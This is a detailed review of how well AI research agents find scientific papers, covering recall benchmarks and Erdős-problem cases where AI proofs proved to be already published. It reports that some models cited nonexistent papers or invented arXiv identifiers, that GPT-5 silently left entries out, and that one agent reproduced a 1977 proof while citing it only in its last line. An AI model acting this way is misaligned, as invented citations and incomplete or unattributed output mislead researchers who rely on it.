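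The comparison with the AI rankings may also be unreliable. The judging model and the ranking methods had nearly the same task and material, so they may share the same idea of relevance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) showed how badly this can distort a result. The study used search results that human assessors had already graded, and built an ideal ranking directly from those grades. On a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, the ideal ranking scored 0.89 under human judgments and the best language-model ranking scored 0.75. When a Gemini model did the judging, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and the language-model ranking 0.95.

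Balog and colleagues used 2024-era Gemini models and short passages, so the size of the bias may not carry over. If its direction does, the 86% and 88% are too high. The 51% is less exposed to this bias, but Balog and colleagues also found that model judges were more lenient than people, which would raise the figure. GPT-OSS-120B also had no information about why an author cited a paper, which would lower the figure, since a work with an unrelated abstract may contain the one proof or negative result that the citing paper needed. Sahu and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones and name that as the next step.

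They also report that people are 2.5 times as likely as the best AI rankings to cite a direct collaborator. They formally define this as citing a paper that shares at least one author with the query paper, so the figure mostly measures self-citation. Such papers made up 5.1% of human citations and about 2% of the AI lists. The difference was smaller for papers by someone who had previously written with one of the query paper's authors, which made up 7.0% of human citations and 5.0% to 5.4% of the AI lists.

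Sahu and colleagues offer this as part of the explanation for the low relevance scores, but their data give it little support. Papers that shared an author with the query paper had an average relevance score of 56 out of 100, slightly above the 51 for citations to distant authors. Authors do favour their own work, but it is no less relevant than the rest of what they cite. The habit still makes a bibliography depend partly on whom the authors know, so an equally relevant paper by strangers is less likely to be in the reference set.

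### What a missed paper means

A low score against a bibliography can overstate the share of important work a reader would lose, because some of the missed papers are background, like PyTorch. When it retrieved 100 papers, the RollingEval pipeline found about 8 of the 37 cited works. If all 8 were among the 19 or so that scored at least 3, its recall of clearly relevant citations was about 43%, roughly double the reported figure. The true value is probably lower, since some of the 8 may have been background.

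This excuse is weaker for TaxoBench, because its reference papers are the ones that belong in a survey's taxonomy. Most of them should be about the topic, but the agents still missed about four in five.

The survey's author chose those 53 papers from a larger number, and another expert would have chosen differently. This affects precision more than recall. Zhang and colleagues infer from o3's low precision that peripheral papers dominated its lists, but the roughly 25 unmatched papers per survey could equally have been good papers the author left out or newer work. If the author's choices are a fair sample of the relevant literature, an agent that finds 21% of them has probably found about 21% of that literature. Highly cited surveys may favour well-known papers, which are easier to find, in which case true recall would be lower.

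*ScholarCatalyst* gives an idea of how much useful work bibliographies leave out. Kim and colleagues found that researchers' finished papers had never cited 43.6% of the papers the researchers marked as useful for the subfield questions. Hindsight may inflate this figure, since the researchers were judging what could have helped a project they had already completed. The figure also excludes useful papers that were in neither the bibliography nor the results of the automated search for candidates.

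People who know a project well don't fully agree about which papers matter to it. Kim and colleagues compared the choices of a single paper's first author and two co-authors. The co-authors identified 43% to 60% of the papers the first author had marked, and 84% to 88% of their picks were also the first author's. One paper is very little evidence, but it suggests that 100% recall is the wrong standard. TaxoBench's human baseline covers only organising papers, so nobody knows what recall a second expert would reach on its benchmark given the same topic.

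Recall can be much higher when the question is narrow and the test for relevance is explicit. Pan and colleagues, whose reference sets use titles and abstracts instead of citations, describe a request for papers on deep reinforcement learning for video summarisation. Three search agents found 11, 8 and 7 of the 11 papers that met the criteria. Pan and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so the scores aren't typical, but TaxoBench has no scores like them, and its topics are broad enough to fill a survey.

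### Asking for novel or disruptive papers

Recall falls close to zero when relevance depends on something a paper's text doesn't show. *SciNet* (Shao, Xu and Li, 2026) asked eight search systems for the most novel or most disruptive papers in a subfield. The reference set was the 50 papers with the best score on a citation-based index, and each system returned 50 papers. The best recall was 1.47% for novelty, from an agent based on o3, and 4.71% for disruption, from one based on the smaller o4-mini.

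The novelty index looks at a paper's reference list and rewards pairs of sources that other papers rarely cite together. The disruption index looks at later papers:

Disruption = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Here N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, and N₂ is the number that cite both. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that the work displaced what came before it.

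Shao and colleagues conclude that every system missed over 95% of truly groundbreaking papers, but the index doesn't justify calling those papers groundbreaking. An obscure paper with three citations scores a perfect 1 if none of the citing papers cites its references. A famous paper scores 0.2 if 900 citing papers don't cite its references and 600 do. No one could identify the top 50 by reading abstracts, and an expert asked for disruptive work would probably name the famous paper.

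The systems did respond to the request under a more ordinary definition of novelty. GPT-5 rated the novelty of the results from their titles and abstracts, and gave the o3 agent's papers 6.6 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for papers from an older text-matching model. The near-zero recall mostly reflects a difference between two definitions of novelty, but it also shows that agents don't work out citation patterns for themselves when a question depends on them.

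### What accounts for the spread

| Test | Starting information | Papers to find | Papers counted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, o3 | Survey title | 53 | 35 | 20.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max | Topic description | 53 | 171 | 25.1% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Finished paper without citations | 37 | 100 | 22.2% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Finished paper without citations | 37 | 10,000 | above 80% |
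| Kim and colleagues, question alone | Early research question | 3 | 20 | 39% |
| Shao and colleagues, novelty | Subfield and a request for novel papers | 50 | 50 | 1.5% |

The number of papers counted has the largest effect on measured recall. In RollingEval, the same system with the same input scores 22% or more than 80% depending on that number. Citation expansion makes the higher figure possible by adding relevant papers to the pool, but the reader benefits only if a later step selects them.

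Recall also depends on the information an agent starts with. In the *ScholarCatalyst* experiment, providing a finished abstract raised recall by 2 to 11 percentage points, and providing a bibliography raised it by up to 35, though the effects may differ in the other tests. The effect of the choice of reference set is harder to quantify. Background citations probably lower the RollingEval scores, and TaxoBench's topics are so broad that an agent can list many reasonable papers that the survey's author did not choose.

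An agent beginning a new alignment project would search from a topic or a question and pass along dozens of papers at most, so the results between 20% and 40% are a better guide to its recall than the 80% result. Results near 20% fit a broad survey of a field, while those near 40% fit a search for the few earlier papers that would help most with a specific problem.

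## Where search agents lose papers

Zhang and colleagues measured 21% recall on survey topics, but that figure doesn't show why the agents missed the other 79% of relevant papers. The index may have lacked those papers, the queries may have missed them, or the agents may have seen them and left them out. Each cause needs a different fix. A better index, for example, won't help an agent that discards good papers. A few tests from 2026 record which papers agents saw during a search as well as which they returned.

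### 19 papers on a heart-muscle protein

In 2006, a review by Niederer and colleagues collected measurements of how strongly calcium binds to the protein cardiac troponin C, which helps trigger each heartbeat. The measurements, intended for a model of heart contraction, came from 19 experimental papers, many from the 1980s. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested whether AI agents could find those papers again. They ran seven deep research agents five times each with the same prompt, which asked for up to 20 primary research articles published before 2005.

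Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, 53.7%, or about 10 of the 19 papers. GPT-5.5 came second with 38.9%, and Edison, an agent designed for literature search, found 29.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%, depending on the run. Mistral 3.5 listed only 4.4 papers per run, so its average recall can't have exceeded 23%. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus also scored below GPT-5.5, and they were the only two that cited papers that don't exist, which made up 29% of the distinct papers GLM cited and 45% of those Qwen cited.

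A reader who looked up Qwen's citations would soon have stopped trusting it. The same check on GPT-5.5 would have confirmed that every paper it cited was real, but would not have revealed that it had missed about 60% of the reference papers. Report length was not a reliable sign of coverage either. Edison's reports averaged 10,000 words, about twice as long as those from Opus and GPT-5.5.

The missing papers left gaps in the data. The agents also had to report each binding strength and the conditions of the experiment, such as species and temperature. Opus 4.8 got 39.9% of these details right, GPT-5.5 37.1% and Edison 34.6%. When Romanov and colleagues gave the models eight of the papers, Opus 4.8 scored 85.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 90.3%, so reading the papers was not the main obstacle. When the agents recovered an experiment and its binding strength, 84% to 89% of the values were within a factor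 of two of the original.

The 19 papers were one team's selection, and some of the other papers the agents listed may have been just as suitable. But the task was to recover measurements that an expert had judged worth using, and even the best agent missed nearly half of the papers that contained them. Opus 5 was already available, but usage limits kept Romanov and colleagues from testing it.

### Papers the agents never saw

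*ScholarCatalyst* allows a finer breakdown of the losses. Researchers marked the earlier papers that had helped or could have helped their projects. Kim and colleagues made sure that all of these papers were in the collection, so gaps in the collection can't explain any of the losses. Two of their three agents searched the collection with a retriever, a program that ranks papers by how close their titles and abstracts are in meaning to a query. Each search returned only the ten closest papers.

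The tool-calling agent, built on GPT-4.1, runs up to five rounds of searches and then scores each paper it found from 0 to 10. The deep research agent, built on o3, splits the question into parts and runs up to 20 searches. The third agent, also built on GPT-4.1, searches the text for exact words and patterns instead of using a retriever. Kim and colleagues compared each agent's top 20 papers with the retriever's top 100 for the original question.

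| Share of the 4,845 useful papers | Tool-calling | Deep research | Exact-text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the retriever's top 100 and the agent's top 20 | 40% | 34% | 6% |
| In the retriever's top 100 only | 30% | 36% | 64% |
| In the agent's top 20 only | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| In neither | 29% | 28% | 29% |

The retriever's top 100 contained 70% of the useful papers. The agents recovered almost none of the rest and lost much of that 70%. Only part of this loss came from agents dropping papers they had found, which is how Kim and colleagues describe it. The tool-calling agent's searches returned 46% of the useful papers and its top 20 contained 41%, so its ranking lost only about 5 percentage points. Its searches missed the other 54%, and at least 25 of those percentage points were papers in the retriever's top 100 that never reached the first ten results of any search it ran. The deep research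 agent discarded many more of the papers it found. It saw roughly half of all the useful papers and kept 36% of the total.

Neither agent beat the retriever's own top 20 for the original question, so the extra searching gained nothing on average. Kim and colleagues traced one search in which it gained nothing. The question was how language-model agents could make better use of past experience in complex tasks, and the collection contained four useful papers.

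The tool-calling agent first searched for the question as written. None of the ten results was useful, but three of the four useful papers ranked between 11th and 30th, so twenty more results would have included them. The agent changed the query instead of asking for more results. It searched for meta-learning in language-model agents, then transfer learning in agents with memory, then transferable skills, and then case-based reasoning and analogy. A sixth search also failed, and the final list contained none of the four papers.

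Follow-up searches do sometimes work. In another trace, on speeding up image generators, the retriever ranked a useful paper below 100th for the original question but first for the deep research agent's second query.

### Index coverage and paywalls

Outside a benchmark, some papers are missing from the index. But these gaps explained only a small part of the losses in Lau and Golder's test of Elicit, and *ScholarCatalyst* shows that large losses occur even when coverage is complete.

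The effect of paywalls is harder to measure. In the troponin test, 37% of the real papers the agents cited were behind paywalls or otherwise closed. An agent can therefore list a paper without being able to open it, probably because titles and abstracts are usually public. Romanov and colleagues suggest that access may still have contributed to the low recall. Edison's results fit that suggestion, since 91% of the papers it cited were open and it found fewer reference papers than Opus or GPT-5.5. But these percentages cover only papers the agents found, and blaming paywalls for the omissions would require evidence that the agents missed closed papers more often than open ones.

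Full text may matter less for finding papers than for using them. When Kim and colleagues let the tool-calling agent read beyond the abstracts of papers it had found, recall in its top 20 changed by at most 4 percentage points. Searches still covered only titles and abstracts, so the experiment doesn't show what a full-text index would add. A paywall is a more obvious problem for extracting data, because the measurement is often in a table that the agent can't access.

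### Wording, and useful papers on other topics

A query can miss a paper that is in the index and free to read. Most commercial deep research agents use proprietary web search services that match surface wording, according to *Sage* (2026), a benchmark for scientific search. Older work is particularly easy to miss this way. The 1980s troponin papers use different terms from modern papers, which caused trouble even for models that had been given the 1980s papers.

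Pan and colleagues traced the video summarisation search in which three agents found 11, 8 and 7 of the 11 reference papers. The wording of the agents' queries explains part of the difference. The best agent, PaperScout, searched for "reinforcement learning" together with "video summarization" and found three new reference papers at once. The other two agents had started by asking for surveys or literature reviews on the topic, and they never found two of those three papers. Both also missed *Video Storytelling*, which PaperScout reached only by following citations.

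Rewording questions does not reliably improve recall. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite 100 of their questions before searching. Adding more specific terms raised recall by 4 percentage points on central questions but lowered it by 5 on subfield questions. Searching with several variants and merging the results changed recall by 3 points or less. Searching with model-written abstracts of imaginary helpful papers cut recall by about 20 points.

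This seems to happen because a useful paper need not share the question's topic. The useful papers were no closer to the question, in words or in meaning, than related papers that the researchers had rejected, and about half came from outside the project's subject area. In one project, a researcher studied why a technique for guiding image generators works. A key source was a 2018 paper on contrastive principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding what distinguishes one dataset from another. The researcher looked for such work only after the project's equations produced a difference between two covariance matrices, which describe how the variables in a dataset vary together. A search based on the original question would probably never have found the paper.

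Better wording should help more when an agent checks whether someone has already done the same experiment, because that earlier paper would at least be on the same topic.

### Hundreds of candidates, none of them right

In *ScholarQuest*, Pan and colleagues gave three agents, PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout, the same database and 1,111 questions. On 20 of the questions (1.8%), none of the agents found a single reference paper, although they examined an average of 895, 613 and 408 candidates respectively.

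Seven of the 20 questions asked for papers that report a particular comparison, such as autonomous robots outperforming robots under human remote control. For that question, the agents found related robotics papers but none of the nine that made the comparison. Six questions excluded something, such as one that asked for work on remote but not local data replication. There, the agents used the excluded term as a keyword and found none of the eight reference papers. Five questions named a dataset or setting, and the agents tended to return popular benchmark papers. The last two combined a method with a use, such as reinforcement learning for collaborative content creation, and the agents found papers that matched only the method.

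Citation expansion can make this kind of mistake worse, because papers on the wrong topic mostly cite other papers on the wrong topic. Some of the 20 failures may instead come from errors in the reference sets, which language models compiled. But experts who checked a sample of the papers labelled strict matches agreed with 86% of the labels, so a set of nine papers is unlikely to be entirely wrong.

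Exclusions remain difficult for newer models. On a smaller set of 100 questions refined by hand, GPT-5.6-Sol found 81.7% of the reference papers for questions that named a setting, but 40.5% for questions with exclusions or similar limits on scope.

### When to stop, and what to keep

An agent can also miss papers by stopping early, though how many it misses varies widely. PaperScout found nine of the 11 video summarisation papers in its first four searches, but didn't find the last one until its 20th call to a search or citation tool. SPAR found its last paper on its 32nd call. By contrast, the deep research agent that searched for work on faster image generators found two useful papers in its first two searches and no more in its next 11 calls.

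Making more calls does not reliably raise recall. On the 100 refined questions, GLM-5.3 made 51 calls per question and found 28% of the reference papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 32 calls and found 41.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol made the most calls, 64, and had the highest recall, 64.8%, but it also had its own prompt telling it to search by keyword, so the extra calls may not be the only reason for its higher recall.

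Within the first 50 results, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini shrinks to only 3.8 percentage points, with recall of 33.4% against 29.6%. Some questions had up to 200 reference papers, so a list of 50 could not have held them all. Still, someone who read only the first 50 results would miss many of the papers GPT-5.6-Sol found.

Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern for the tool-calling agent on the central questions of 23 projects published between May and August 2026:

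| Model running the agent | Useful papers seen | Useful papers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 47% |

The newer models found far more of the useful papers in their searches but left more of them out of the top 20. With only 23 questions, small differences mean little, and some of the finished papers may have been in Fable 5.1's training data. Still, the table suggests that ranking will account for more of the loss as models get better at searching.

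A search agent can leave a good paper out of its final list even when the retriever ranks it first. For a question about the theoretical limits of chain-of-thought reasoning (having a model work through a problem in written steps), the deep research agent's first search returned two of the four useful papers, ranked first and fifth, and its second search returned one of them again. After 22 calls, the agent left both out of its final list.

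Giving the model a longer list to rank doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues had models choose the five best papers from the retriever's top 20 and then from its top 160. On central questions, Claude Fable's recall rose from 31% to 37%, and GPT-4.1's only from 27% to 28%. The larger pool contained more useful papers, but also many more papers that only looked useful.

### Losing papers that the user has named

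Agents can lose papers even when they don't have to judge relevance. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three chatbots the exact titles of arXiv papers and asked for each paper's bibliographic entry. An ordinary web search for each title had returned the right paper first. The chatbots usually succeeded with three titles at a time but usually failed with ten.

| Chatbot | Failed requests, 3 papers | Failed requests, 5 papers | Failed requests, 10 papers |
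|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 26% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 13% | 48% |

One wrong or missing entry counted as a failure of the whole request, so longer requests were bound to fail more often. If each paper had carried the same independent risk as in the three-paper requests, the failure rates for ten papers would have been about 7%, 27% and 10%. The actual rates were far higher, so the longer requests made each entry less reliable.

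Wu and colleagues found that the chatbots' search tools returned many more sources than the user asked for, often with conflicting details. GPT-5 tended to respond by leaving entries out. Gemini always returned the requested number, but 35% of its ten-paper answers contained invented arXiv identifiers that pointed to other papers. A user can notice GPT-5's missing entries by counting, but only because they supplied the titles.

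In one open-ended example, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for papers from August 2023 on a way of watermarking AI-generated text, and it reported finding none. When they named a paper and asked whether it fitted, GPT-5 agreed. They interpret this as GPT-5 failing to find the paper but still being able to judge its relevance, though it may have agreed because chatbots tend to accept suggestions. The three models they tested are now old, and they used the ordinary chat interfaces instead of deep research modes. The simplest remedy, asking for one paper at a time, adds little work for an automated system.

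### Bias toward highly cited papers

Language models favour famous papers when they write references from memory. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models' reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues, along with more recent work and shorter titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from several models and found that the references that existed had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields.

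That comparison exaggerates the bias. People also cite famous papers more often, by definition, so the fair comparison is with human reference lists, not the typical paper. Leaving out invented references probably raises the medians too, because a model is more likely to remember a famous paper's details correctly. In the same test, the two models that invented the most references had the lowest medians among their real ones.

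There is less direct evidence about agents that search. The drift toward popular benchmark papers in *ScholarQuest* is one sign of the bias, but it appeared in a handful of failed questions. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) notes that earlier studies can't separate a paper's prestige from its content, since a well-known paper may also be the better match. A citation bias in search agents is plausible, particularly when they follow citations, but its size is unknown.

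### Repeated runs find different papers

Running the same agent again can considerably change how many papers it finds. In the troponin test, Opus 4.8 found between 7 and 14 of the 19 papers, depending on the run. GPT-5.5 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points compared with 14.7 for Opus. A single run of Opus could have made it look slightly worse than GPT-5.5 or nearly twice as good.

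*ScholarQuest* seems to show the opposite, but it reports averages over 170 to 322 questions, in which variation on individual questions largely cancels out. Pan and colleagues ran their three agents three times each, and average recall for each type of question typically varied by less than half a percentage point. An average over 300 questions could be that steady even if recall on each question varied by about 8 points from run to run. The agents also searched a fixed database, whereas the web changes.

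Search engines are another source of variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a deep research model, reports that Google's results for the same 100 queries differed noticeably between two almost simultaneous requests, and differed more after a week. An agent could therefore make identical decisions every time and still find different papers.

Different products overlap even less. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists by two of the troponin researchers, describes running one prompt three times on each of the deep research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The nine reports cited 157 papers in total. Only three papers appeared in all nine reports, and 136 were each cited by only one tool.

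Agents are more consistent about topics than about sources. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one commercial agent with the same prompt. The overlap between two runs is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations, AI models and other entities that the reports mentioned, but just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. At that level, two reports with 50 sources each would have about one in common. The overlap between lists of papers may be higher, because the runs produced general reports rather than literature searches, and a document available at two addresses would count as two sources.

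*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* estimates that pooling results from several runs roughly doubles coverage. Researchers can also use the overlap between runs to estimate how many papers all of them missed. But pooling mainly recovers papers that one run missed by chance, and runs that share an index and a retriever tend to miss many of the same papers.

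## The Erdős problems: new proofs that were already published

In most of the tests so far, a missed paper only lowered a score, but in mathematics, missing a single paper has several times led people to announce a result as new when it had already been published.

The clearest cases come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that by 17 October 2026 the site listed 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved.

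Most of the other problems are marked "open". Bloom warns in *Erdős Problem #486*, the page for one of them, that papers he doesn't know about may already contain a solution, and asks readers to search before putting in much effort. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a similar definition, under which "open" means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and found none. The label is therefore the result of a literature search whose recall nobody has measured. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI had much to do with the site, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that some of those had been solved years earlier.

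### Ten solutions in October 2025

Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing the site in October 2025 when problem 339 struck him as too easy to be unsolved. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11 (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

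*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that researchers gave GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of the page for each problem labeled "open", and told it to look for a solution despite the label. GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem, while a mathematician doing the same search has to guess which words an earlier author used or follow long chains of references.

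eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke's post described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about that solved the problems. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post came down and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

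Bloom also said that GPT-5's literature searching was already impressive without the exaggeration, and he was right. It had found ten solutions that he had missed while maintaining the list. The task suits an AI tool because finding one paper that solves the problem is enough, and a mathematician can read the paper to confirm the solution. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the problem may be unsolved or the search may have missed the solution.

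There were more published solutions to find than these ten. Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through literature search. Newer models and newly added problems account for some of these, but probably not all.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran the agent Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in early December 2025. Aletheia writes solutions with the Gemini Deep Think model and checks them with a verifier. It returned 212 answers that the verifier marked as potentially correct.

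Mathematicians then graded the answers. They set aside 12 as too ambiguous to mark, found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed, and judged 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Usually Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's site. That left 13 answers to the intended problems.

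Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions. For five, Aletheia itself cited the earlier work. For the other four, it wrote a proof, and people later found an earlier one.

| Problem | Where the answer already was | Did Aletheia cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman | Yes |
| 591 | 2010 paper by Schipperus | Yes |
| 705 | Work by O'Donnell, published in 2000 | Yes |
| 992 | 1994 paper by Berkes and Philipp | Yes |
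| 1105 | 2005 paper, plus an unpublished manuscript by Yuan | Yes |
| 397 | 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | No |
| 659 | 2014 blog post with most of the argument | No |
| 935 | November 2025 comment on another problem's page | No |
| 1089 | Remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | No |

The five answers that Aletheia cited are theorems in research papers or manuscripts, or follow from them. A search of titles and abstracts wouldn't find the four it didn't cite. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Aletheia's task was to solve the problems rather than survey the literature, so these cases aren't a clean measure of its recall. But they are consistent with the troponin and machine learning searches, where papers could be online and still be hard to find.

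Aletheia's answer to Problem 333 reproduced the argument of Erdős and Newman's 1977 paper and cited the paper only in its last line. Without that line, the answer could have looked like a new proof. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of the same problem. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from GPT-5.2, and Barreto believed this was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search.

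### From nine new solutions to four

Aletheia's other four answers, to problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051, appear to be new, although two solve only part of a problem. At one stage the team had counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the answers privately to outside experts, and again after they published. The last change came when Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's solution to problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted on the page for problem 367.

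Feng and colleagues say all of these reductions came from disentangling the literature and none from a mathematical error. One reason is that the answers still on the list had already passed the experts' check of their proofs, so the remaining risk was mostly that someone else had solved the problem first.

The other reason is the kind of problem Aletheia could solve. A problem that is easy enough for the agent but still marked open has probably stayed open because few people looked at it. Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of the problems they resolved to obscurity, not difficulty. Someone who proved one of these results decades ago might have put it in a footnote or never published it. Feng and colleagues say mathematicians' own results very rarely turn out to be repeats in this way, so the rate here probably overstates the risk for harder problems.

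The literature to search also includes Erdős's own papers. Aletheia solved problem 75 as stated on the site, which had accurately copied the statement from one of those papers. But Erdős had misstated the question in that paper and stated it correctly in two others, so the team dropped the answer.

A count of new results is likely to start too high, because finding an earlier published solution can only lower it. Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound, and they think it plausible that someone had already found the remaining solutions too. Their experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

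A reader quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), which records discussions among users of the proof checker Lean, joked that the paper was a long way of saying Bloom hasn't read every relevant article. The joke fairly describes the nine old solutions, but the DeepMind team also believed for a while that some of them were new, even though it had specialists checking.

### Problem 1089 and the 1981 remark

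Problem 1089 concerns g_d(n), the smallest number such that any g_d(n) points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances among them. In the plane, the five corners of a regular pentagon have only two distances, the side and the diagonal. Any six points have at least three, so g₂(3) = 6. Erdős asked how g_d(n) grows as d increases, and in particular whether g_d(n) / dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit.

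Aletheia answered by bounding g_d(n) from above and below. For three distances, the lower bound comes from the d(d + 1)/2 points with d + 1 coordinates where exactly two coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0. The coordinates of each point add up to 2, so the points all lie in a flat d-dimensional slice of the larger space. Any two of them are √2 apart if they share a 1 in one position and 2 apart if they share none. A set of d(d + 1)/2 points can therefore have only two distances, so g_d(3) must be larger than d(d + 1)/2.

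For the other bound, Aletheia cited a 1983 theorem by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, which implies that a set with only two distances has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. Together these give

d(d + 1)/2 + 1 ≤ g_d(3) ≤ (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 + 1

Both bounds, when divided by d², approach 1/2 as d grows, so g_d(3) / d² does too. Using n − 1 ones instead of two gives the general limit, 1/(n − 1)!, for every n ≥ 2.

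The argument is correct, but Bannai and Bannai had already given the answer in a 1981 remark, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Their work concerns the largest set of points with a given number of distances, while Erdős asked how many points guarantee a given number of distances, so a search for his wording might not have matched it. Howlett credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues say that their human experts found it.

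Aletheia had come very close, as its reasoning log mentions the 1983 paper, whose title ends in "II", many times but never shows it opening the first part. Bloom's site also contained a lead. A January 2026 copy on primereboot.pages.dev lists the 1983 paper on the page for problem 502, a related question about sets with two distances.

Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. The evidence is circumstantial, because the log can show which pages the agent opened during the run but not what the model learned in training. The construction with two 1s is also simple enough for a capable model to find on its own, and the page for problem 502 credits it to one of the DeepMind team's mathematicians.

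The team could rule out copying for problem 935, because van Doorn's comment appeared after the model's training cutoff and Aletheia, according to its log, never opened the page. Whether the model copied a result affects who deserves credit and how strong the evidence is of the model's ability. It doesn't affect novelty, since both results already existed.

### Checking a proof and checking its novelty

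A reviewer can check a proof with little more than the statement, the argument and the theorems it cites, and can point to any step that fails. To check that the proof is new, the reviewer has to rule out an earlier proof anywhere in the literature, perhaps in different notation or by an author who had never heard of the problem. If the search misses an earlier proof, that doesn't create an error in the new one that a reviewer could notice.

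Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended questions. They had expected the mathematics to take the most effort.

Formal verification checks only the proof. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. It doesn't compare the theorem with published work, so an old theorem passes as easily as a new one. After Aletheia had solved Problem 397, for example, other people independently found the same solution using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a tool that writes Lean proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records that the problem then turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test. A forum page about the test already included a comment on the question.

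Only a tiny share of the literature is formalised in Lean at present. If all of it were, a program could search it for matching theorems, but someone would still have to recognise that a remark about sets with few distances answers a question that Erdős phrased the other way round.

People can overlook even their own work. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten problems they had solved but not yet published. They first tried the problems on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. According to Howlett, a solution to Martin Hairer's problem soon turned up online. Hairer, a Fields medallist, had forgotten about a partial proof on his own website, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had preserved it.

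### Harder problems, borrowed steps

AI has since produced much stronger mathematical results than these. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Such a famous problem is much less likely than problem 1089 to have a forgotten solution.

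For the same reason, a benchmark built from well-chosen problems is safer than one that covers the whole list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026, which Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of them, and that no model it tested had training data recent enough to include those solutions. The models therefore could not have copied the new solutions, but an overlooked older solution would still count as a success.

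With harder problems, a new result may depend on an important step that was already published. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by its Astra model, one of which improved the best bound on how densely balls can be packed in very high dimensions. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) called this result deeply impressive, but pointed out that OpenAI had presented an idea as new when it had appeared in a 2016 paper that he co-wrote and OpenAI hadn't cited. When he typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google, the paper was the first hit. As an author, Miller knew what to search for, but the OpenAI manuscript discusses the same concepts, so anyone checking the draft could have run that search.

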